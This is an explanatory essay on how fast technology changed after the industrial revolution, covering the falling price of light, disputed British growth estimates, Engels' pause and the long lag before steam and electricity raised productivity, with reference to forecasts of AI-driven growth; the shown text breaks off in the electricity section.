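# The uneven pace of technological change since the industrial revolution, and what it implies for forecasting AI

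## How the pace of technological change is measured

The pace of technological change is the speed at which people invent new techniques, turn them into things others can use, and produce more or live better as a result. For most of history it was slow. A farmer in 1600 worked with tools his great-grandfather would have recognised. The industrial revolution, the move to powered machines and factories that began in Britain in the later eighteenth century, started two centuries of much faster but uneven change. Some fields advanced quickly for decades and then stalled, and some inventions took half a lifetime to affect more than a few people.

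In 1700, most people in a British town spent the evening in near-complete darkness, as Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson describe in *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006). News travelled at the speed of a horse or a sailing ship, a long sea voyage took months, and nobody knew what caused infections. By 1850, the town had gaslight and very likely a railway station, and the electric telegraph could send a short message between cities in minutes, but infection was still almost as poorly understood. By 1950, the town had electric light, radio news and penicillin, and an airline passenger could cover in hours a distance that had once taken months.

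These changes are large, but listing them doesn't show whether light changed faster than travel, or whether change was slower before 1850 than after. That comparison requires a number. The economist William Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) provides a good one for light by measuring the working time a person needs to earn 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a modern bulb gives off in an hour. (The lumen is the unit of visible light, and a candle gives about 13.) Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* quotes his figure for 1800, about five hours. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), gives three hours for the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second for the late twentieth. In 1950, according to an article reproduced by the Cato Institute, sixty hours' work earned enough to buy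 28,723 hours of bulb light, or about seven seconds of work per 1,000 lumen-hours. The working time needed did not quite halve between 1800 and 1850, then halved about once a decade over the next hundred years.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists describe whole economies in the same way. They usually measure gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and often divided by population. The growth rate is the percentage by which GDP rises in a year. The doubling time is how long GDP takes to double at that rate, which is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage.

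British output per person grew about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, according to Clancy (2026) in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* Output per person would double in roughly 1,000 years at the first rate and roughly 70 at the second. Clancy argues that people read too much into the comparison between the industrial revolution and explosive growth today.

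Even the faster rate is hard to notice from one year to the next, because a bad harvest or a slump can hide it. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the early factory age, dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth, according to a column reprinted in Business Insider's *An Amazing Chart On Energy Use During The Industrial Revolution*.

For recent decades, economists often prefer to measure labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, because output per person also rises when people work more. The Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) cites an OECD figure for labour productivity growth of 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023 in the G7, the group of seven large rich economies. At that rate, labour productivity takes well over a century to double. Explosive growth means world output growing by roughly 20 to 30% a year or more, though the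 threshold varies by author. At 20%, an economy doubles in under four years. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects predictions for growth with AI that range from 10% to 100% a year. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, which would mean doubling every 14 to 18 years.

Growth rates can change, and the shape of the growth path matters as much to a forecaster as today's rate. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table below compares the three types using quantities that start at 100 and reach 200 after 50 years.

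| The quantity reaches | Linear (adds 2 a year) | Exponential (about 1.4% a year) | Hyperbolic (the rate doubles with each doubling in size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | year 50 | year 50 | year 50 |
| 400 | year 150 | year 100 | year 75 |
| 800 | year 350 | year 150 | year 87.5 |
| 1,600 | year 750 | year 200 | year 93.75 |

An observer in year 50 who knew only the starting and current values could not tell the three quantities apart. By year 94 the hyperbolic quantity is growing 16% a year, up from 1% at the start, and in year 100 it would become infinite. No real economy can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must eventually end. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the hypothesis that the world economy followed roughly such a path from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. Growth has since fallen well below that path, according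 to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*.

On an ordinary chart, exponential and hyperbolic growth look much the same: a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. They are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height on the vertical axis. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, with a steeper slope for a higher growth rate. Hyperbolic growth still bends upwards, while linear growth flattens out.

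### The four dates of a technology

GDP describes a whole economy, but each technology has its own pace. A technology's arrival has at least four dates: its invention, the first product that ordinary buyers can use, the diffusion of that product (its spread among the people, firms and countries that could use it), and its effect on output. Much confusion comes from treating these as one event.

Electric light in Britain shows how long a technology can take to spread after its invention. Practical filament lamps date from 1879, but most towns had an electricity supplier only by the mid-1890s, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. Even then few houses had electric light, and the rapid switch from gas came in the 1930s. Cost explains part of the delay. Electricity at first cost five times as much as gas, and electric light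 was cheaper only because the lamps were ten times as efficient. The effect of electrification on output is harder to date, but Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, describes it as a classic example of a radical technology that took a long time to produce results.

The adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place, was about fifteen years for mains lighting in a typical British town. Mains lighting then took about another forty years to reach the rest of the town. Both figures are accurate, so a writer can make electric light seem to have spread quickly by quoting only the first, or slowly by quoting only the second.

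Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then level once most people who want the technology have it. Performance often follows one too. Visualizing Energy reports that the efficiency of the electric lamp rose fivefold between 1879 and 1913. Human Progress puts the filament bulb at 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14.2 in 1990, also a little over fivefold. The two series may not match exactly, but together they suggest that nearly all of the filament bulb's improvement between 1879 and 1990 came in the first 35 years. The compact fluorescent lamp then reached 68 lumens per watt in 1992. The price of light fell over a long series of S-curves, as new kinds of lamp replaced those that had levelled off, and cheaper fuel and electricity also helped. This makes forecasting difficult because the steep middle of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth while it is happening.

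Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) dates the usual examples: steam power from the late eighteenth century, electricity from the late nineteenth, and information and communications technology from the late twentieth.

### From one technology to the whole economy

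Rapid progress in one field can leave barely a trace in the total. Between 1800 and 2000, by Fouquet and Pearson's figures, British GDP per head rose fifteenfold, which is a doubling about every 50 years. Over the same period the price of lighting fell more than 3,000-fold, halving at least every 17 years or so. (That is slower than once a decade because it leaves out the rise in wages and takes in the sluggish years before 1850.)

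One reason for the gap is that people spend a smaller share of their income on something once it is cheap. Coyle notes that electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP today and printing 0.5%, though the economy could not function without either. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) makes the same point about food: if agricultural productivity doubled again tomorrow, the gain would hardly show up in the GDP statistics.

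Another reason is the bottleneck, a step that cannot be sped up as much as the others and so limits the speed of the whole process. If one hour of a ten-hour job cannot be shortened, the job will still take at least an hour, however quickly the rest gets done. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* reports that the economist Charles Jones compares this to a system of pipes in which the narrowest pipe limits the flow.

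To estimate how much technology contributes to economic growth, economists use growth accounting, which splits growth into the parts due to labour, capital and total factor productivity (output relative to the combined inputs). Some studies also credit a share of growth to a single technology. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) gives labour a weight of 40%, and education, fixed capital and land 20% each, for most of the centuries before the 1830s. Suppose that in one year labour and education each grow 1%, fixed capital grows 2% and land does not grow. The combined inputs then grow 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1%. If output grows 1.3%, the remaining 0.3% is growth in total factor productivity.

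Total factor productivity is the usual measure of technical progress. Economists calculate it indirectly, as the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. It therefore reflects better organisation and mistakes in the data as well as better machines. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

### What GDP misses

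New goods cause the best-known problem. To compare output across years, statisticians have to adjust for inflation, which requires tracking the price of the same thing over time. In the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Tim Harford gives the example of the journey from Lisbon to Luanda in Angola. If passengers switch from the steamship to the aeroplane and willingly pay twice as much, they are buying a faster and better journey, so it makes little sense to record that its price has doubled.

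Nordhaus calculated the price of light itself rather than the price of the appliance that produced it. He burned 20 pounds of firewood, then lit a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and measured the light from each with a meter. Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) takes the same approach, combining the price of the fuel, the price of the equipment and how efficiently the equipment turns fuel into light. Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, and had understated the growth of output accordingly. Light is an extreme case and a small part of anyone's budget, so the same correction can't be applied to GDP as a whole. But the finding suggests that GDP understates progress most where a new product has completely replaced an old one.

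GDP also leaves out the value of longer lives. It counts the doctor's fee and the price of the medicine, but not the years of life gained. Around 1800 one child in four died before its first birthday, according to Stephen Davies in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did Capitalism Actually Help the Poor?*, a lecture summary rather than a demographic study. When a baby survives, GDP per head even falls slightly at first, because the country has one more person but no more output yet.

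Population distorts the older figures even more. Before the modern era, better techniques tended to increase the population rather than income per head. Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel* lists the loom, the watermill, the printing press and many other inventions that had little effect on world GDP per head for this reason. The opposite happened after the Black Death reached England in 1348. Broadberry finds that income per head grew slightly faster in the half-century after 1350 than in the first half of the nineteenth century. It grew because fewer people shared the land and capital, rather than because techniques had improved.

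### How firm the early figures are

No government compiled GDP in the Middle Ages, so historians have had to reconstruct it. For English farming, Broadberry and his co-workers use manor accounts from 1270 to 1492 and lists of dead farmers' possessions from 1553. For the sixty years in between, they infer farm output from wages and prices. They estimate construction partly from records of cathedral building, and they assume that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as the population, which rules out any productivity gain in those sectors. The territory covered also changes, from England to Great Britain in 1700 and to the United Kingdom in 1870. Britain is the well-documented case, whereas the long world series that AI Impacts analyses depends on what it calls "crude estimates" of early income per head.

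Gregory Clark, who works from wages and other incomes instead of output, sees no lasting improvement in English living standards before the early nineteenth century. In *The Industrial Revolution*, he estimates that efficiency growth rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year within about 50 years of 1800, a much sharper break than Broadberry finds.

Small errors matter a great deal when growth is this slow. If the estimate for 1252 were a fifth too high, growth over the next four centuries would be nearly 0.12% a year instead of 0.07%, and the doubling time would drop from 1,000 years to 600. The choice of dates has just as large an effect. Broadberry gives 0.13% a year for 1086 to 1700, while *English Economic Growth*, by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, gives 0.20% for 1270 to 1700. These differences come mostly from the dates. Income per head hardly changed between 1086 and 1270,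 so starting in 1086 lowers the average, and a series ending in 1652 leaves out most of a new spell of growth that began around 1650. Growth in the later nineteenth century was fifteen, eight or five times as fast, depending on which earlier period is used for comparison. For 1700 to 1870, which includes the industrial revolution, Broadberry's figure is only 0.48% a year.

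## The British industrial revolution, 1760 to 1860

Many people in Britain at the time thought they were watching a revolution, even though growth was only 0.48% a year. In 1806 the statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the last thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) quotes him against the economic historians who have since found little sudden change in the national figures. Colquhoun was looking at textiles and steam engines, while the historians were adding up the whole economy. Much of the argument over how fast Britain changed is about how to reconcile these two views.

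### Cotton, iron and coal

Until the 1760s a spinner made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the middle of that decade, let one person work several spindles at once. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which drew out the thread with rollers, in 1769, and Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of both machines. Harold Catling, a historian of the mule, estimated that Indian hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. He put the figure at about 2,000 hours for Crompton's mule in 1780, about 300 for power-assisted mules by the mid-1790s, and about 135 for Richard Roberts's automatic mule in 1825. Between 1780 and 1825 the labour required fell by half about every 12 years, not much slower than the later fall in the working time needed to buy light.

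Weaving mechanized more slowly than spinning. Cotton manufacturers often ran steam-powered spinning mills while employing many handloom weavers at home, and Berg and Hudson note that they continued to do so long after powered looms became available. Yarn therefore became cheap well before cloth did.

Ironmakers traditionally smelted ore with charcoal, so their output depended on the supply of wood. In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made by baking coal, but most British furnaces changed over only after 1750. Henry Cort's puddling process of 1784 let ironmakers use coal for wrought iron as well. The largest fuel saving came later, from heating the air before blowing it into the furnace, a method James Neilson patented in 1828. At the Clyde ironworks in Glasgow, making a ton of pig iron took about eight tons of coal in 1829 and under three in 1833.

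Energy from coal in England and Wales rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1850, and coal's share of all energy rose from 61% to 92%, according to the historian E. A. Wrigley's figures, reproduced in *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021). But miners still cut coal by hand. In a passage that Berg and Hudson quote, the economic historian Joel Mokyr contrasts coal, which grew well with manual methods, with papermaking, which grew slowly even as it mechanised. The growth of an industry's output is therefore a poor guide to how much its technology changed.

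### How fast industries produce slow totals

An industry's contribution to the growth of the whole economy is roughly its share of output multiplied by its own growth rate. If an industry with 5% of output grows 6% a year, it adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 percentage points to national growth. If the rest of the economy grows 1% a year, it adds 0.95 points, for a total of 1.25%. The fast industry's output doubles every 12 years, but national growth is only a quarter of a point higher than if the industry had also grown 1% a year.

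Total growth speeds up later even if no single industry's growth does. After 30 years at the same rates, the fast industry has grown almost sixfold and makes up about 18% of output. It now contributes 1.1 percentage points to the economy's annual growth of 1.9%. A sudden change in a small industry would therefore produce a gradual acceleration in the national figures.

The example holds prices fixed, but cotton goods became much cheaper as their output grew, which makes total growth harder to estimate. Historians who value all the cloth at its high early price give cotton a large share of total output and find fast growth, while those who use the low later price find slower growth. Economists call this the index number problem, and neither choice of price is wrong. The choice matters most when one industry is changing much faster than the others, as cotton was.

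### How fast the whole economy grew

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the first thorough attempt at national accounts for the period in *British Economic Growth 1688–1959* (1962), by combining output estimates for each sector. They concluded that output per head began to rise after 1785 at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the eighteenth century. According to Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003), their figures imply a rise of 87% between 1760 and 1831, or about 0.9% a year.

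Two economic historians cut these figures sharply in the 1980s. In *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), Harley built new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates indicated. Nicholas Crafts re-estimated output for the whole economy in a 1985 book. He inferred farm output from population, incomes and prices, and assumed that services had grown in line with population before 1801. He estimated that output per head rose only 29% from 1760 to 1831, or about 0.35% a year, with almost no growth between 1760 and 1780. He also estimated that total factor productivity grew 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1801 and 0.7% a year from 1801 to 1831. Cotton alone may have accounted for half the productivity gains in manufacturing.

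The Crafts-Harley revision also changed historians' view of the years before 1760. The revisionists and earlier historians agreed on the size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century, so slower growth until then meant a larger economy at the start. Wrigley calculates that, at Crafts's growth rates, national output in 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had supposed. On these figures, Britain was already well ahead of most of Europe by 1760, and historians have to look to the seventeenth century or earlier to explain why it pulled ahead.

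Broadberry and colleagues' long series, which estimates yearly output for farming, industry and services, has since supported the lower figures. Their estimates imply that output per worker rose a little under 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, looked for changes of trend in the new series and found no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before the industrial revolution and one after it. This is compatible with the small positive average growth rates Broadberry reports for the centuries before 1700, because a single jump in income after the Black Death raises the average without creating a trend.

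### Measuring productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse and colleagues avoid estimates of output altogether for the early centuries and work from wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series for so long a period. Their reasoning starts from land. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

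log of real wage = constant + log of productivity − α × log of population

α measures how strongly population growth pushes wages down. The paper estimates it at 0.7 using the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. At that value, if the population doubles and nothing else changes, the wage should fall by nearly 40%. If the wage stays the same instead, productivity must have risen by about 60%.

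English wages and population in 1630 were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could not have changed much in between. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. "When Did Growth Begin?" dates the start of productivity growth to about 1600, but this date is quite uncertain. The paper's simple model gives a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. Crafts and Mills's later date, the 1660s, may be compatible with this estimate, because population was growing in the early seventeenth century and could have absorbed the first gains in productivity before they raised income per head.

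Estimates of how sharply productivity growth accelerated after 1800 depend heavily on the model. The simple version gives growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and 19% a decade afterwards. Adding capital lowers these to 3% and 16%. The preferred version also lets land become less important after 1760, as steam engines replaced power that came from food, fodder and firewood. Rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very fast, which suggests that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. This version puts productivity growth at 2% a decade before 1800 and 5% after 1810.

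The figure drops from 16% to 5% because the preferred version classes the escape from dependence on land as a change in the structure of the economy, whereas the other versions count it as productivity. Most people would call replacing horses and firewood with steam engines technical progress under either classification. The model also assumes in advance that the second break came in 1810, so it can estimate how much growth changed around then but not whether 1810 is the right date.

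Gregory Clark's view of a sharp break near 1800 rests on a different calculation. He averages the real payments to workers, landowners and owners of capital, reasoning that the same inputs can earn more only if they produce more. Strangely, his series puts English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 series that created a false drop of more than a fifth in the 1540s. Clark described such swings, if they are not measurement error, as "quite inexplicable". The problem lies mostly before 1600, so it does not rule out a sharp break around 1800, but it makes the long flat stretch before the break less convincing.

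| Estimate | What it measures, and from what | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | Output per head, from sector estimates | About 0.9% a year, 1760–1831 |
| Crafts | Output per head, from revised sector estimates | About 0.35% a year, 1760–1831 |
| Broadberry and colleagues | Output per head, from annual sector estimates | 0.48% a year, 1700–1870 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | Productivity, from wages and population | Zero before 1600; about 0.2% a year, 1600–1800; about 0.5%, 1810–1860 |
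| Clark | Productivity, from wages, rents and returns on capital | From near zero to near 1% a year within about 50 years of 1800 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing, and output per head can rise faster than productivity when each worker has more capital. Still, every growth estimate in the table is at or below 1% a year. The current dispute is over whether Britain's economy grew slowly or hardly at all in the two centuries before 1800.

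### What the totals leave out

Berg and Hudson argue that national growth rates are the wrong place to look for the industrial revolution, partly because the underlying data are weak. Crafts relied on estimates of how many people worked in each occupation, and the margin of error for broad groups such as industry and commerce could be as high as 60%. Those estimates came mainly from burial records, which contain little information about the work of women and children, a large and growing part of the manufacturing workforce. The early spinning jenny, for example, had a horizontal wheel that suited the posture of children aged nine to twelve. Crafts's sample of industries also left out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering.

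They also object that aggregate figures would miss important changes even if the data were perfect. British output of wool textiles rose 150% during the eighteenth century, which is under 1% a year. But Yorkshire's share rose from around 20% to around 60%, so its output rose to about seven and a half times its earlier level, while output in the rest of the country grew by only about a quarter. Merchants and clothiers in Yorkshire had to find new forms of credit, new markets and new kinds of cloth, and none of this is visible in the national total. New machinery could also lower measured productivity at first, because early engines broke down and workers had to learn new skills.

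These are good reasons to distrust small differences between estimates, but they do not show that growth was faster, because large errors can make an estimate too high or too low, and a region can boom at the expense of its neighbours. Later research partly supports the critics. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts accepts that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. This means fewer workers joined industry afterwards, so output per industrial worker must have risen faster than he and Harley had believed, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

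In *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), Peter Temin tried to determine how widespread the improvement was using trade data rather than national accounts. In the standard trade model he used, countries export the goods they make relatively well. If only cotton, iron and a few other industries had improved, Britain should have exported mainly those goods and imported more of its other manufactures. Temin argued that the export data did not fit this pattern, so many more industries must have become more productive.

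Harley and Crafts (2000) replied with a model that included farming. Britain's population was growing on a fixed amount of land, so the country had to import food and pay for it by selling goods abroad. That need encouraged exports in general, including from industries that had not improved much. The trade data are therefore weaker evidence for widespread progress than Temin supposed, although they don't prove that progress was narrow. In a lecture, Allen (2010) points out that many less famous industries became more productive between 1500 and 1850, although their progress in the decades after 1801 is disputed.

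### Why Britain, and why then

Robert Allen's own explanation is that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal were worth developing in Britain before they were worth developing elsewhere. For example, a machine that costs 100 a year to run and saves 200 days of work would save 200 in wages if workers earned 1 a day, but only 80, less than its running cost, if they earned 0.4. On this account, an inventor in a low-wage country could have had the same idea and had good reason not to develop it.

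In a critique that DeLong (2018) quotes, Jane Humphries argues that Allen's high-wage explanation relies on men's earnings and underestimates how much food women and children needed. She suggests that cheap and compliant female and child labour, rather than high wages, encouraged the new methods. The objection is serious because women did most of the hand spinning that the first machines replaced, so women's wages are the relevant ones for explaining the jenny. Allen's explanation also takes high wages as given, so it can help explain the burst of invention after 1760 but not the earlier growth that had made Britain prosperous.

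Wrigley emphasises energy. Before coal, almost everything people used, including food, cloth, fuel and most power, came from plants or animals. Land limited the supply of all of these, so more of one often meant less of another. Coal removed this limit. Energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, while energy from sources other than coal rose by only about 70%. It is hard to see how the land could have supplied the difference.

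The timing is a problem for this account. Coal already provided half of the country's energy in 1700, a century before the main acceleration, and steam contributed little to measured productivity before 1830. Cheap energy may have been necessary for growth to continue, but it does not explain why people in Lancashire started inventing spinning machines in the 1760s, since many of those machines ran at first on muscle or water.

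A third group of explanations concerns institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which made the Crown share power with Parliament and the courts, gave investors secure property rights. Bouscasse and colleagues object that productivity had already risen 34% between 1600 and 1680. They also find no jump afterwards, with growth of 4.2% a decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. Their estimates still leave roughly a one-in-four chance that growth began after 1680, so the objection is strong but not conclusive. Better institutions may still have helped sustain growth. Mokyr puts more weight on the spread of useful knowledge, and *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) does find that English scientific and technical publishing sped up by the mid-eighteenth century.

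These explanations overlap more than the disagreements among historians suggest. Coal is part of both Allen's and Wrigley's accounts, and trade could have created the merchants who demanded better institutions. Historians have only one first industrial revolution to study, so they cannot see what would have happened without coal or Parliament.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that factory owners were growing rich while their workers suffered. The economic historian Robert Allen called the early nineteenth-century decades in which wages lagged behind output "Engels' pause", which is usually dated to about 1790 to 1840. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey has cited it as a warning about artificial intelligence. In the version he popularised, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%.

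Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, went back over both numbers. Allen's method, applied correctly, gives a 39% rise in output per worker. The rise in wages depends on whose series one uses:

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

With the two higher wage series, wages nearly kept up with output or overtook it. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer those series, but even with Allen's wages he finds a smaller gap than Frey did. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose 15.9% and real wages rose 11.6%. Wages fell further behind after 1820 but had closed most of the gap by 1850.

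Whether owners took a growing share of income is a separate question, and the answer depends on the prices used to adjust wages for inflation. Comparing wages with the cost of living, such as bread and rent, shows what workers could buy. Calculating labour's share of national income requires comparing wages with the prices of everything the country produced. Wages rose faster by this second measure because cotton and other manufactures, many of them exported, were becoming cheaper. Allen had no suitable series of output prices, so he used the cost of living and found that labour's share fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860. Crafts, using newer prices from Broadberry and colleagues, finds that it rose to 60.2%. The share going to profits did grow, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

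Crafts and Bouscasse et al. both attribute the slow rise in living standards to population growth, which averaged 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, three times as fast as in the previous seventy years. Earlier, the population could grow by only about 0.5% a year without wages falling. Crafts estimates that in the earlier economy the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter, so he regards even the small rise as a good result. Allen also gives population a large role, alongside slow investment. The evidence that living standards stagnated in the late eighteenth century is fairly strong, but the evidence that machines caused the stagnation by shifting income from workers to owners is much weaker, partly because productivity itself was growing so slowly.

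A national average can still hide severe losses. Handloom weavers lost their trade to the power loom even as the average wage rose slightly. Robert Owen, who ran a cotton mill, wrote in 1820 that working people could no longer get the comforts their labour had once bought.

### Why Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected growth to stop

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the prospect of prolonged growth while living in Britain, where it was beginning. Smith wrote in 1776 that a country could become only as rich as its land and position allowed. Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population would keep doubling, while the food supply could at best grow by the same amount in each period. Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would push farmers on to poorer land, making food more expensive and raising rents until profits were too low to encourage further investment.

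Experience supported them. By 1630 England had returned to the wages and population of 1300, as Malthus's theory would predict. Smith also had the recent example of the Netherlands, which Wrigley believes he was right to treat as the model for Britain's path. About 40% of the Dutch workforce was in farming in the 1670s, a share England reached only around 1800. A third of the Dutch lived in towns by 1700, but their economy then stalled for a century. An observer in 1776, judging by what usually happened to the richest trading country in Europe, would have expected Britain to stall too.

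Growth was too slow for statistics to have changed their minds, had anyone compiled them. By Crafts's estimates, output per head was flat in the two decades around the publication of *The Wealth of Nations* and grew about a third of 1% a year in the two decades before 1801, a rate at which it would take about two centuries to double. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800.

All three economists treated the importance of land as permanent, but by 1860 land mattered much less. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, if land has its pre-industrial weight, productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually raises wages to about four times the level they would reach without that growth, after which population growth cancels any further gain. With land's much lower weight in 1860, the same productivity growth can raise wages nineteenfold. Malthus's mechanism still operated in 1860, but the limit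 it set was so high that it no longer held wages down in practice. Malthus could have seen the steam engines that were bringing this about, but in 1798 they were still a small part of the economy, and Britain had never before outgrown the limits of its land.

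## Steam, electricity and computers: the delay before productivity rose

By 1800, steam engines had been pumping water out of British mines for more than eighty years, but they still supplied less than a third as much power as water wheels did. People also used electricity and computers for decades before national productivity rose. The table gives approximate dates for each technology in the country that led its development.

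| Technology | First working devices | Wide use | When productivity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Thomas Newcomen's mine pump, 1712; James Watt's engine, patented 1769 | Level with water power by 1830 | Largest contribution 1850–70 |
| Electricity, United States | Thomas Edison's first generating stations, 1881–82; first factory motor, probably 1883 | Half of factory power by about 1919 | 1919–29 |
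| Computers, United States | Electronic computers, 1940s; microprocessor, 1971 | Offices in the 1980s | Mid-1990s to mid-2000s |

The length of the delay depends on which invention it is measured from. Steam took about 80 years to raise productivity counting from Watt's patent, but nearly 140 counting from Newcomen's pump. Computers took about 50 years from the first electronic machines of the 1940s, but only 25 from the microprocessor. Electricity took about 40 years from Edison, so the delays get shorter if computers are counted from the microprocessor, but not if they are counted from the 1940s. These dates are good evidence that delays of decades are normal, but weak evidence that they are getting shorter.

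### Steam

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the yearly growth of British labour productivity. Steam could raise output per worker in two ways. Workers could have more steam power to use, which economists call capital deepening, or the same power could become cheaper to supply, which frees resources for other uses and counts as growth in total factor productivity.

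For 1870 to 1910, for example, he calculated the effect of capital deepening by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker, 3.9% a year, by steam engines' share of national income, 2.2%. The result is about 0.09 percentage points a year.

He estimated the second effect from the fall in the cost of steam power. One horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in 1900 prices, including coal, labour, interest and wear. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so its users would have paid about £37.7 million more each year at the 1870 cost. That was 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year spread over forty years. The two effects add up to 0.14 points a year. The same calculation for railways, which ran entirely on steam, adds another 0.07, bringing the total to 0.21.

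| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Between 1800 and 1830, steam raised output per worker by well under 1% in total. Most of the later gain came from railways. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 Britain had invested the equivalent of 30% of a year's GDP in its railways. Engines in mines and factories took longer to raise output, and their contribution was still growing at the end of the century.

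Steam was slow to raise productivity mainly because it was expensive at first. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and for many users water was cheaper. Watt's engine worked at low pressure. Engineers knew that higher pressure would save coal, but it required much stronger boilers, and textile mills could not use it profitably until the Lancashire boiler of the early 1840s. For the same work, Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

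These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains steam made possible elsewhere that engine owners were not paid for. Before 1850 these were probably small, since the major textile machines had first run on other kinds of power. Crafts calculated in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that crediting steam with all the productivity growth in cotton between 1830 and 1860 would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to its contribution. Spillovers may have been larger after 1850, when better engines gave factories a steadier flow of power and steamships cut the cost of trade. Including them would therefore increase steam's total contribution, but would probably also place more of it after 1850.

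Growth accounting also cannot show how much poorer Britain would have been without steam, because people would have invested in something else, such as more water wheels. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

### Electricity

The economic historian Paul David wrote the best-known account of electricity's delay, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David remarks that people in 1900 might have said dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899, seventeen years after Edison began selling electricity, about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Motors took another two decades to supply half of factory power.

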